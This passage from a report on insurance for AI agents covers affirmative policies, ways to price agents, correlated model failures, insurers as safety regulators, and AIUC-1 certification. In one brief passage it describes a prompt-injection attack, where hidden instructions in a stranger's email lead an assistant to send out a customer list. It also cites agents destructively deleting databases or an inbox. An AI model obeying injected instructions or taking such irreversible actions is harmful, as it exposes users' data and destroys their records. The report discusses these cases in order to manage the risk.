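A firm that loses its silent cover can look for affirmative cover, in which the insurer names AI losses and charges for covering them. On 11 February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026), which sells AI voice agents for customer service and sales, announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. AIUC-1 is a safety certification from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer.

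*AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (TBPN Digest, 2026) reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, which are false statements by an AI system. For example, a voice agent might promise callers a refund that the company doesn't offer. Air Canada lost a case over a refund policy its chatbot had invented, but it had to pay only C$812, which is less than most business deductibles. The cover would be more useful if an agent made the same false promise to thousands of callers.

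AIUC sells up to $50 million of cover per customer, but other insurers carry the risk. AIUC is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on insurers' behalf, and it had raised only $15 million from investors, too little to pay a claim of that size itself. ElevenLabs mentions only "leading insurers" in its announcement and gives no limit or exclusions. It had more than three million agents in use at the time, so even if it bought the full $50 million, a faulty update that affected every agent would leave about $17 of cover for each.

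It is also unclear how far the policy protects a business that uses one of these agents. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* describes cover for the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. But ElevenLabs encourages customers to get their own AIUC-1 certification, which suggests they may need separate cover. A shop that uses an ElevenLabs agent should check whether the policy names it before relying on the announcement.

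Munich Re has sold AI insurance, called aiSure, since 2018, so this was not the first such policy, despite TBPN Digest's title. The insurer and customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the AI system misses it. That suits a system that makes the same kind of decision many times, such as screening mortgage applications. It might be useless to the payroll company, because an agent could delete the database and still meet its target by completing 99.9% of its tasks correctly.

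Other policies could cover different parts of the $450,000 loss. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI, so it might pay the clients' $150,000 but not the company's lost income. AXA XL's cyber extension covers only firms that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, so the payroll company would not qualify. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover for AI errors and underperformance, backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital. That description fits the deleted database more closely, though payment would depend on the policy's exact wording.

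Small firms have had fewer options. In November 2026 the cyber insurer Cowbell launched a separate policy for them, covering AI agent losses that fall outside standard cyber and general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). According to *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026), the San Francisco startup Harbor plans to monitor a customer's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. It had just raised $10 million, which would cover 22 losses like the payroll company's if Harbor spent the money on nothing else.

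Affirmative cover may be narrower than its marketing suggests. Leung and colleagues counted AIUC's policy as covering 44 of their 55 threats, but they were coding public claims and warned that the actual contracts would cover less. Even by this count, no AI policy covered "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval.

The most important gap is correlated loss. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could make thousands of agents fail at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from such failures for now. If the payroll company's agent deleted the database because of a bad model update, even a policy written for AI agents might not cover the loss.

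Buyers of specialist AI policies also have less protection than buyers of ordinary insurance. RAND found that no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the admitted market, where state regulators review policy wording and a guarantee fund pays many claims if an insurer fails. Regulators have approved many exclusions from ordinary policies but have mostly not reviewed the specialist policies meant to replace that cover.

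### Does missing cover slow adoption?

CSIS argues that AI exclusions will slow adoption because many businesses effectively cannot do things they are unable to insure. The best-known evidence for this is a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. Over 90% of them wanted AI cover. Insurers fund the Geneva Association, and the respondents buy insurance for a living, so neither is neutral on whether companies need more of it. Companies that want cover might also use AI without it.

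In the survey of business leaders, about 60% admitted slowing down AI projects, which is a more relevant decision. But their stated reason was fear of errors and malfunctions, not a lack of insurance. Insurance would pay for some of the damage from a deleted database, but the company would still have angry clients. Many of these leaders may have been waiting for more reliable software.

Meanwhile, companies have adopted AI quickly. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, cites a McKinsey figure that 88% of organisations use AI regularly. Corporate spending on advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025, when affirmative cover was scarce. ElevenLabs' customers were already using three million voice agents when it announced its insurance policy. The lack of specialist insurance did not stop companies from adopting AI, although some might have moved faster with it.

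Most companies still had silent cover during this growth, so it does not show that they would carry on without any cover. Some may have assumed that their existing policies would pay, and others may never have checked. The ISO exclusions took effect only in 2026, and insurers usually add exclusions at renewal, so many firms have yet to face the choice that worries CSIS.

Many firms could reasonably carry the risk themselves. If the payroll company's agent saves $60,000 a year and has a 2% chance each year of causing the $450,000 loss, the expected loss is $9,000 a year, so the company gains $51,000 a year on average without insurance. A large company could also absorb the loss if it happened, so the lack of insurance should matter more to small firms.

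AIUC estimates that poor AI insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion of GDP over a decade. It scaled an International Monetary Fund forecast of the gains from AI using two different scores for how prepared the country's institutions are. The $200 billion is about a tenth of the forecast gain. But AIUC assumed that insurance would make the difference between the two scores, so the estimate is not evidence that it does.

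Exclusions are more likely to slow adoption through customers' contracts. Businesses routinely refuse to hire suppliers who can't prove they have the required insurance. If the payroll company's clients insist on professional liability cover that includes AI, and its insurer adds Berkley's exclusion at renewal, the company may have to switch off the agent or lose the clients, even if it is willing to carry the risk itself. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing agent use at firms whose policies gained an exclusion in 2026 with agent use at similar firms whose policies did not.

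## How can an insurer price an AI agent without a claims history?

An insurer that sells affirmative cover for AI agents has few past claims on which to base its prices. Many insurers avoid the problem. Joerg Proeve, an insurance consultant, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that technology companies can buy ordinary professional liability cover with an AI clause added. The insurer sets the premium from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as it would for a maker of payroll software. S&P Global reports that Testudo can quote within an hour from "high-level factors" about the customer's model provider, application and business, though that leaves little time to test the agent itself.

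### Why last year's claims mislead

Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. Claims can take more than a year to settle, so a table of past claims mostly covers agents that customers have since replaced. Changes to driving software also lower the credibility of old records, but a robotaxi keeps doing the same job, whereas a company can take an agent that summarises invoices and have it paying them the same afternoon.

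Customers are also using agents far more. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents involving advanced AI grew by about 100% a year between 2023 and 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. The table applies those growth rates to an invented customer.

| (invented) | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to the agent | 10,000 | 45,000 |
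| Incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents per 1,000 tasks | 1.0 | 0.44 |

Suppose a customer's AI agents cause 10 incidents one year and 20 the next, while doing 4.5 times as many tasks. An insurer that assumes the number of incidents will stay the same expects 10 and charges too little. One that applies the first year's rate per task expects 45 and charges more than twice what it should. An insurer would have to measure usage and keep updating the rate to avoid both mistakes.

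Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their growth figures are shaky. Their incident index averages public reports, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about content they acted on and accounts they banned. It mixes real harm with allegations and misuse that the companies stopped. A company that looks harder for misuse also reports more of it. The usage index mostly measures consumer products, although insurers care more about businesses, which have good reason not to publicize their failures. There are only three yearly data points, and some of the 2023 figures are missing.

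Trout and colleagues removed one or two data series at a time, and the incident rate still fell in 44 of 45 combinations. That rules out a single odd series as the cause of the decline, but several series could share a flaw, such as growing under-reporting. Their one comparison within a single company, OpenAI, shows a much smaller improvement. Its moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 between 2024 and 2025 and its daily messages by a factor of 5.8, so the rate fell by about 12%. Better detection may have hidden some of the improvement.

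A lower incident rate would not necessarily mean smaller claims. Air Canada had to pay C$812 after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has sued Google over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

The same model also carries very different risks for different customers, so an insurer cannot set a sensible price knowing only which model a customer uses. Xu and colleagues assume that an agent with read-only access exposes $2,000 of assets on average, a coding agent $35,000, and an agent in financial operations $250,000. In their simulation, an insurer that charged every user of a model the same price overcharged low-exposure customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and undercharged financial ones by up to $55,000. The dollar amounts depend on the assumptions, but a uniform price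 would overcharge low-exposure customers and undercharge financial ones regardless.

### Test scores instead of claims

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers estimate future losses by testing the customer's agent, much as they might test a car before anyone has crashed one. Their outline of a price is:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

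Insurers can estimate the severity of a failure from similar human mistakes and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave and record the worst result. They can estimate the probability of failure per task by running the agent on realistic work. They also need to know the exposure, or how much the agent is used, ideally from the model provider's records. They then raise or lower the price based on the agent's permissions and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the risk that one fault affects many customers at once.

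Suppose a bank's customer service agent makes 4 costly errors in 10,000 test conversations. It will handle 100,000 real ones in a year, and an average error costs $500. The expected loss is 0.0004 × 100,000 × $500, or $20,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 because the agent needs approval to move money, by 1.5 because it works in finance, and by 1.2 for accumulation. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $28,800 ÷ 0.9, or $32,000. (All these figures are invented, and a real premium would also have to cover the insurer's expenses.)

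With four observed errors, the true average could be anything from about 1 to 10, so the fair premium could be anywhere from $9,000 to $82,000. The insurer can narrow this range without waiting for accidents by running a million test conversations. If those produced 400 errors, it would know the error rate to within about 10%. No motor insurer could collect evidence that fast. But more testing doesn't help if real customers ask things the testers never thought of.

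The multipliers are harder to justify than the error rate. Trout and colleagues give good reasons for some of them, such as the discount for following the "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and sending messages or making important changes. An email assistant with all three could read a stranger's message containing hidden instructions, find the customer list and send it to the stranger. Removing any one power prevents this attack. An insurer can check such permissions fairly easily, but nobody has the claims data to tell whether the discount should be 10% or 60%. The simulated insurer in Yuan and colleagues' study also adjusts its price for the AI vendor and each firm's dependence on AI, and the researchers had to choose an overall pricing multiplier, 2.95, themselves.

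Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security. These precedents show that customers and insurers will accept such pricing, but not that the discounts match the losses avoided, which the cyber record gives some reason to doubt.

### What a good score can hide

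Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argues that standard AI benchmarks are a poor basis for a premium. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) summarises the broker's report, which notes that developers increasingly tune models to do well on the tests that buyers use to judge them. Benchmarks also provide little evidence of whether many customers' agents would fail at the same time.

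Trout and colleagues largely agree about benchmarks, which they consider too blunt to price a particular deployment. They would rely on tests built around each customer's work, which answers part of the objection if the insurer can get access to the model. When Gallagher Re wrote, Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to selected partners, and the firm's Ed Pocock warned that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." An insurer could still test a restricted model through a customer with access, but it would see only that customer's version.

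An average score also hides the pattern of failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. The average for the same five models was 85.8%.

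If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did better because their errors cluster, so they fail some questions repeatedly and almost never fail others. This should worry an insurer, because a customer whose daily work includes a question the model tends to fail could make repeated claims, and so could every other customer who uses the same model for the same work. The percentages do not carry over to agents, since Kelly and colleagues set single questions and chose ones that at least one model had already got wrong.

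A discount for using the latest model would need its own evidence, because a newer, more capable model is not necessarily more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats reliability as separate from capability and covers whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with unusual conditions and recognises when it is likely to fail.

Proeve's objection applies to every kind of test. An underwriter needs evidence that worse scores go with more claims, and needs to know how much those claims cost, but Proeve has not seen anyone show this publicly. Insurers could start gathering the evidence now by scoring each customer's agent when they sell the policy and comparing the scores with claims a year later. Proeve also points out that Armilla and AIUC both test agents and sell the insurance, so their scores are not independent. Hartford also inspected the boilers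 it insured, but it had to pay when its inspectors missed a crack. A firm that tests agents and passes the risk to another insurer has less to lose from a generous score.

### Reading the agent's log

Xu and colleagues take their evidence from the agent's trace, the log of every action it took during a job. Every job can leave a trace, even though most never lead to a claim, so an insurer that reads the traces can learn from thousands of risky actions that happened to end well.

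One of their worked examples is a coding agent that repairs the way a program reads dates and then updates a company's live database. The log contains ten actions. Most only read files or run checks, and carry no risk because they change nothing. The agent edits one file, which scores 0.081, and then rewrites the live records without a trial run. The method gives each action five scores. For the database update they are:

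| Score | What it measures | Value | Weight for coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility (α) | How hard the action is to undo | 0.90 | Multiplies the rest |
| Blast radius (β) | How much the action could affect | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty (γ) | How unsure the agent's choice is | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Timing (δ) | Where the action falls in the job | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Attribution (ε) | How clearly the log ties a loss to the agent | 0.90 | 0.25 |

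The risk of the action is:

r = α × (0.35 × σ(β) + 0.25 × γ + 0.15 × δ + 0.25 × ε) = 0.621

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because α multiplies everything else, an action that the company can completely undo has a risk of zero, however much it affects.

The risk of the whole job, R, is 60% of the average action's risk plus 40% of the risk of the worst actions. In this example it is 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621, or 0.29. The probability of a loss is then σ(6R − 3), or 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

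An insurance policy would not cover all of that. The general formula for the expected claim is:

E[L] = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

In this formula, p is the probability of a loss, v is a discount for losses that are hard to blame on the agent, and ρ is the share that the customer agrees to keep. The last factor is the average payment on a loss S after applying the deductible D and the limit C.

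The premium uses the same rule as before, with a fixed cost added:

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L) + administration

L is the insured loss, θ is the margin (5% here), and λ is the weight (0.3 here) on CVaR₉₅, the average of the worst 5% of losses. The example leaves out the deductible and the other policy terms, so the premium is 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324.

Nobody would pay $12,324 to insure a repair to some dates in a database, so the price is more useful as a sign that the agent should try the update on a copy first. Xu and colleagues suggest pausing an agent when the estimated probability of a loss passes a threshold, such as 15%, and the next action is hard to undo.

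That threshold depends on small choices in the method. Xu and colleagues define the "worst actions" elsewhere as the riskiest fifth, which would be two of the ten here, but in this example they count only the riskiest one. Averaging the worst two would lower the probability from 22% to about 13%, and the agent would go ahead with the update unchecked.

### How well do the logs predict losses?

Xu and colleagues first tested their method on 25,000 simulated jobs. A flat price for every user of the model differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for prices based on the logs.

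The simulation made a job's probability of failure unusually easy to estimate. It first assigned each job a probability and then generated the action scores from it with a little random noise, so the method only had to infer the probability from the scores. Real logs may contain much weaker evidence of how likely a job is to fail.

Xu and colleagues tested their risk score on 5,000 real logs from coding agents and found that it separated failed jobs from successful ones somewhat better than chance. They measured this with AUC, the probability that the score rates a randomly chosen failed job as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. The score's AUC was 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. A neural network trained on the same logs reached only 0.676, so the score's simplicity is not the main reason it falls short.

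A weak predictor can still be useful to an insurer, which needs to price groups of jobs correctly but can be wrong about most individual ones. But a failed job is not the same as an insured loss, since an agent can give up on a bug without harming anything, or fix the bug and delete a folder in the process. In a small test on customer service tasks, fewer risky actions could even go with more failures, because agents sometimes failed when company policy blocked them from acting.

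The bigger gap is in the dollar figures. No insurer has published claims from AI agents that Xu and colleagues could use, so they wrote rules that assign a loss to each log. They based the scale of the losses on 31 public incidents, including a $460 million trading error at Knight Capital in 2012. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but found the reasoning behind the loss fully convincing for only 53.7% of the logs and partly convincing for the rest. Even when a reviewer agrees that a label looks sensible, that doesn't show how often such a loss happens or how much it costs. Xu and colleagues accept this, and present their results as a way to compare pricing methods rather than as rates that an insurer could charge.

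The method also works only for agents with a defined job and limited permissions. The number of comparable logs an insurer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features it tracks, and a general-purpose agent with access to everything has no natural limit on the number of features. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers should cover particular roles, such as checking contracts or fixing code, and should not cover open-ended agents until someone narrows what they may do.

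Getting the logs may be difficult even then. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that after the agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, it was hard to work out exactly what the agent had done and why. Proeve adds that customers fear an insurer will use their records against them in a dispute. An insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it could also face a claim for negligence, which gives insurers a reason not to look. Trout and colleagues hope that model providers and cloud companies will supply usage data directly, as some cloud companies already do for cyber insurers.

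### When is a review worth its cost?

An accurate premium does not make an agent safer. Insurance can move the payroll company's $450,000 loss to an insurer, but it does not restore the deleted database. To prevent the deletion, a person could review the command first, or the agent could run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm.

Checking everything would use up much of the time that the agent saves. Xu and colleagues' rule is to step in when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose an engineer's review costs $80, their default for coding work, and catches 80% of bad deletions. For the payroll company, a review pays for itself when:

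probability of a bad deletion × 0.8 × $450,000 > $80

For a command to delete live data, an $80 human review breaks even when the chance of a mistake is about 1 in 4,500. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, each review avoids an average loss of $360. The same command in a test folder risks nothing, so a rule that sends every deletion to a human would waste $80 on reviewing it.

Xu and colleagues compared several rules on 1,000 real coding logs. The first figure in the last column follows from the 72% reduction they report for their own method.

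| Rule | Share of jobs checked | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Charge an accurate premium, check nothing | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Check every job that uses a listed dangerous tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Check when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| Check when a panel of AI reviewers recommends it | 51.3% | About $3,100 |

The comparison supports targeted checks over blanket ones, but nobody reviewed these jobs. The researchers assumed how much loss a check would prevent, and they used the same rules to choose which jobs to check and to assign the losses. In practice, some expensive mistakes would come from actions the rules had rated as safe. An insurer could get better evidence by requiring reviews for a random half of its customers' risky commands and comparing claims between the two halves.

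### One fault, thousands of claims

An insurer usually relies on having many customers to smooth out its losses, since a bad year for one is an ordinary year for most of the others. A fault in a widely used model would break that pattern by causing losses for many customers at once.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a shared model fails and costs every policyholder $1 million. In all other years each policyholder loses $1,000. The average loss per policy is:

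0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

The standard deviation is:

√(0.01 × 0.99) × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) ≈ $99,400

The next table compares this with customers who face the same odds but fail independently of one another.

| Policies sold | Standard deviation per policy, independent failures | Standard deviation per policy, shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99,400 | $99,400 |
| 100 | $9,940 | $99,400 |
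| 10,000 | $994 | $99,400 |

Selling more policies makes the average loss more predictable when failures are independent, but it makes no difference when a failure is shared, because all the customers have losses in the same year. Spreading the policies evenly over three models that fail independently would help a little, reducing the figure to about $57,400.

An insurer that charged 10,000 policyholders only the average loss would collect about $110 million a year. In a normal year it would pay $10 million in claims and look very profitable. In the year of the shared failure it would owe $10 billion, or 91 years of premiums.

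An insurer would probably not learn about the risk of a shared failure from its own claims record. If the chance of one is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance that ten years pass without any (0.99¹⁰), and an insurer that relied on claims from those years would estimate the average loss at $1,000, an eleventh of the true figure. Testing each customer's agent separately might not reveal the risk either, if a later update introduces the fault.

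The charge for the worst 5% of outcomes does account for shared failures, but it makes the premium much higher. The worst 5% of years consist of the 1% with a shared failure and 4% that are ordinary, and the average loss across them is $200,800. With the margins from the database example, and ignoring administration, the premium would be 1.05 × $10,990 + 0.3 × $200,800, or about $71,800. That is more than six times the expected loss of $10,990, and many customers would go without insurance at that price.

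Even a charge like that may not bring in enough money. In a separate simulation by Xu and colleagues, premiums with λ at 0.3 covered the year's claims and administration in only 23.8% of cases. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. Unlike a real insurer, the simulated one had no investors' capital or reinsurance to draw on, so these percentages overstate the danger of collapse. The simulation still shows that an insurer needs money set aside for the worst years, even if it has better information about each customer.

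Trout and colleagues recommend excluding shared model failures for now, which would cut the premium in the example to about $1,350 but leave the customer with the 1% chance of losing $1 million. The insurer would also have to prove which losses fall under the exclusion. Trout and colleagues concede that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the underlying model or from how the customer set up the agent.

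## Could insurers set the safety standard for AI agents?

Insurers can test AI agents before covering them and refuse to cover those that fail. If companies need this cover to win customers, the test becomes a de facto standard, which they must meet even though no law requires it. The factory mutuals made sprinklers a standard in this way, but cyber insurers spent years competing for customers by asking applicants fewer questions. Legal scholars disagree about which outcome is more typical.

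### Can insurers regulate better than the state?

The best-known case for insurers setting safety standards comes from two law professors, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*. They argue that governments often lack the information needed to regulate risky behaviour. An agency may inspect only a small sample of the firms it oversees, and a court sees only the evidence the parties present. Insurers already have to collect information about risk to set prices, and they lose money when they misjudge that risk.

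Insurers also have reasons to use the information. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps whatever it doesn't pay out in claims. Competition should give insurers another reason. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $200 alarm prevents $500 of expected claims. An insurer can require the customer to buy the alarm and cut the premium by $350, which leaves each of them $150 better off. A rival that doesn't require the alarm has to give up $150 of profit to match the offer.

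In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Ben-Shahar and Logue add that insurers turn vague legal duties into plain rules. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care, while a claims adjuster presumes that a driver who hit the car in front was at fault. One of their best examples is Lojack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each tracker also protects other people's cars. An owner has no reason to pay for that benefit, but a company insuring many of the cars does. Insurers often took 20% off the premium for cars with Lojack.

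Most of the examples show insurers giving discounts, inspecting and advising, but not how much harm the same customers would have caused without insurance. Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, consider the comparison with that uninsured harm decisive. Suppose an uninsured firm causes $100,000 of harm a year. With insurance it takes less care and causes $130,000, but the insurer's inspections then cut that to $110,000. The inspections prevent $20,000 of harm, yet the firm still causes $10,000 more than it did uninsured.

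Abraham and Schwarcz don't count deductibles as regulation either, because a deductible is just the part of the loss the firm has not insured. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, partly accepts this but replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour a lot.

Sceptics also doubt that insurers always want to prevent harm. A liability insurer pays for successful claims, and legal advice can sometimes reduce those more cheaply than safety measures can. Trout cites research which found that insurers covering employers against discrimination suits mostly coached them on how to avoid being sued. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a worse case in cyber insurance, where insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information. An insurer may also hesitate to pay for safety research that its rivals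 can copy.

Motor insurance offers evidence for both sides. Trout cites one study that found strong signs of moral hazard among insured drivers, and another in which US drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. The monitored drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so the effect might be smaller for other drivers. The two results are compatible if insurance makes people careless by default and close monitoring can reverse that.

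Trout, who works for AIUC, concludes that insurers are best at setting safety standards when they have a few large customers, rare catastrophic losses and clear rules about who is liable. Trout's main example is US nuclear power. Operators already had liability insurance when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Afterwards they set up an inspection body, INPO, and a mutual insurer, NEIL. A plant must belong to INPO to buy NEIL's cover, and INPO's findings affect the premium. But the federal regulator can also revoke a plant's licence, so operators with poor safety risk more than a higher premium.

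Liability law may be the biggest obstacle to insurers setting the safety standard for AI agents. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI warns that insurance probably won't make companies safer unless they are liable for the harm they cause. The payroll company's vendor, for example, owes at most $6,000 for the deleted database, so its liability insurer has little reason to prevent the deletion. The payroll company's own insurers could lose much more, but they have no contract with the vendor and cannot make it redesign the agent.

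### What anaesthetists learned from malpractice claims

Trout and colleagues point to anaesthesia as a field where insurance data saved lives. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists read insurers' files on closed malpractice cases. In many of the worst cases, the patient had stopped getting enough oxygen and nobody had noticed in time. The reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented many of these injuries. Anaesthetists could monitor patients better with a pulse oximeter, which clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath.

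Both devices became routine. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths, and with lowering premiums and making insurance easier to get.

The timing suggests a smaller role for the project. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted monitoring rules in 1985, and the society approved its first national standards in 1986, before the project published its main findings. Oximeters were also becoming cheaper, anaesthetic machines were getting better alarms, and drugs and training were improving. The claims files gave doctors more reason to adopt the devices, but many would probably have done so anyway.

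It is hard to show even how much the oximeter contributed. In a Danish trial of about 20,000 surgical patients that Jakob Møller and colleagues published in 1993, staff with oximeters noticed far more cases of low oxygen, but their patients did not have significantly fewer complications or deaths. The trial was too small to show whether oximeters prevent deaths. If anaesthesia kills 1 patient in 10,000, each half of the trial would have had about one such death.

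Anaesthetists, not insurers, analysed the files and wrote the standards. Insurers mainly helped by sharing their records, which is easier to copy than an inspection system. The findings stayed useful for a long time because patients need oxygen in every operation, but a study of AI agents' failures in 2026 could go out of date with the next model. Even so, two sceptics of insurance, Schwarcz and Wolff, want regulators to require standardised reports of AI incidents, according to CSIS.

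### Inside AIUC-1

AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025, is an early attempt to tie a safety standard for AI agents to insurance. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Its staff also led the writing of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the main report in favour of insurance-backed standards, although most of its 37 authors work elsewhere. AIUC's founders make the same case in a magazine article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist), which compares AI insurance to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia.

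Large companies have had some influence on the AIUC-1 standard. The consortium behind it includes Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose writer is also a member.

AIUC-1 covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. In spring 2026 it had 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to *axigetik*, a listing from Cabahu, which helps vendors prepare for the standard. A vendor could therefore pass by adopting only the mandatory half of the controls.

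The vendor and its auditor first agree on which agent the certificate will cover, and they review how it works, according to the audit firm Sensiba. AIUC then tests the agent. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with an AIUC founder and an auditor from Schellman, describes thousands of simulated attacks and a 100-page report. The auditor separately checks the vendor's policies, records and controls. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows that the British standards body now does this work too.

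The auditor returns once a year. AIUC repeats the technical tests at least quarterly and updates the standard every quarter. Passing makes a vendor eligible for the insurance that AIUC arranges. ElevenLabs' voice agents passed in early 2026. Trout and colleagues hope that other insurers will treat such standards as a minimum for cover and use the audit reports to speed up underwriting.

Other AI frameworks deal with the same risks in different ways. The table compares how they would treat an airline's agent that invents refunds.

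| Scheme | What the airline or its vendor does | Who checks | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Adds safeguards against false statements and submits the agent for testing | AIUC and an auditor | The agent did well in those tests |
| ISO 42001, an international standard | Identifies the risk, makes someone responsible and keeps records | An accredited certification body | The company has a process for managing the risk |
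| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, US government guidance | Follows suggestions for measuring and reducing false statements, which NIST calls "confabulation" | Nobody | There is no certificate |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Answers a questionnaire about its AI controls | The company itself at the first level; the next level adds an ISO 42001 certificate | The company reports having the controls |

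AIUC-1 is the most useful of these to an underwriter who wants to know how often the agent invents refunds. An airline could hold an ISO 42001 certificate even if its agent made false promises every day, as long as the airline recorded the problem and had a plan to deal with it. The ISO process would still matter after an update, when AIUC's last test results might no longer apply. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to look for both certificates.

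An agent that passes every test may still make many errors in use. Suppose AIUC runs 3,000 test conversations about refunds and the agent makes no false promises. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 false promises in a million calls. Ordinary callers are probably less likely than testers to trick the agent, so the real number may be lower.

### How could a private standard become binding?

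Insurance is the most direct route. AIUC already requires certification for the cover it arranges, but on a small scale. AIUC-1 would become hard to avoid only if other insurers adopted it, or if customers demanded cover that vendors could get only through AIUC.

Customers can also demand the certificate itself. Many software buyers already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's review of how a company protects its customers' data, although no general law requires one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that customers and procurement teams are pressing companies to prove they govern AI properly. This is evidence of demand for some kind of proof, but not necessarily for AIUC-1. Zeltser, who has followed such certifications for years, thinks AIUC-1 is at the start of the several cycles it usually takes before a new certification's standing becomes clear.

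Courts could make the standard matter even to companies whose insurers and customers ignore it. To decide whether a defendant in a negligence case took reasonable care, a court may look at published standards and what other companies do. If most airlines had certified their agents, a customer could argue that an airline without a certificate had been careless. Trout and colleagues also expect a clear standard to reduce correlated legal risk. Without one, a single ruling against a common practice could expose thousands of policyholders to liability at once.

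This is a forecast about AI agents, but courts have long used private safety codes as evidence in other industries. However, meeting the usual standard does not guarantee a defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeal court held tugboat owners liable for lost coal barges because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tugs at the time had none either. A court could likewise decide that a certified agent needed a safeguard that AIUC-1 had left optional.

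Legislators could settle the legal effect in advance by licensing private verifiers. The non-profit Fathom developed this model, in which the government decides which harms to prevent and licensed organisations work out how to test for them. In a report funded by Fathom, CSIS describes several versions.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Law, with a voluntary pilot of up to five verifiers from July 2027 | A court can count verification as evidence |
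| Ohio, House Bill 628 | In committee | A court presumes that the company is not liable for a verified risk |
| California, Senate Bill 813 | Bill | Certification protects the company from some liability |
| Great American AI Act | Draft in Congress | Large AI developers must hire a licensed verifier every six months |

Connecticut law provides for licensed verification, but the first verifiers cannot start until 2027. Illinois and New York already require outside audits of the largest AI developers, but they neither license the auditors nor give the results any legal effect.

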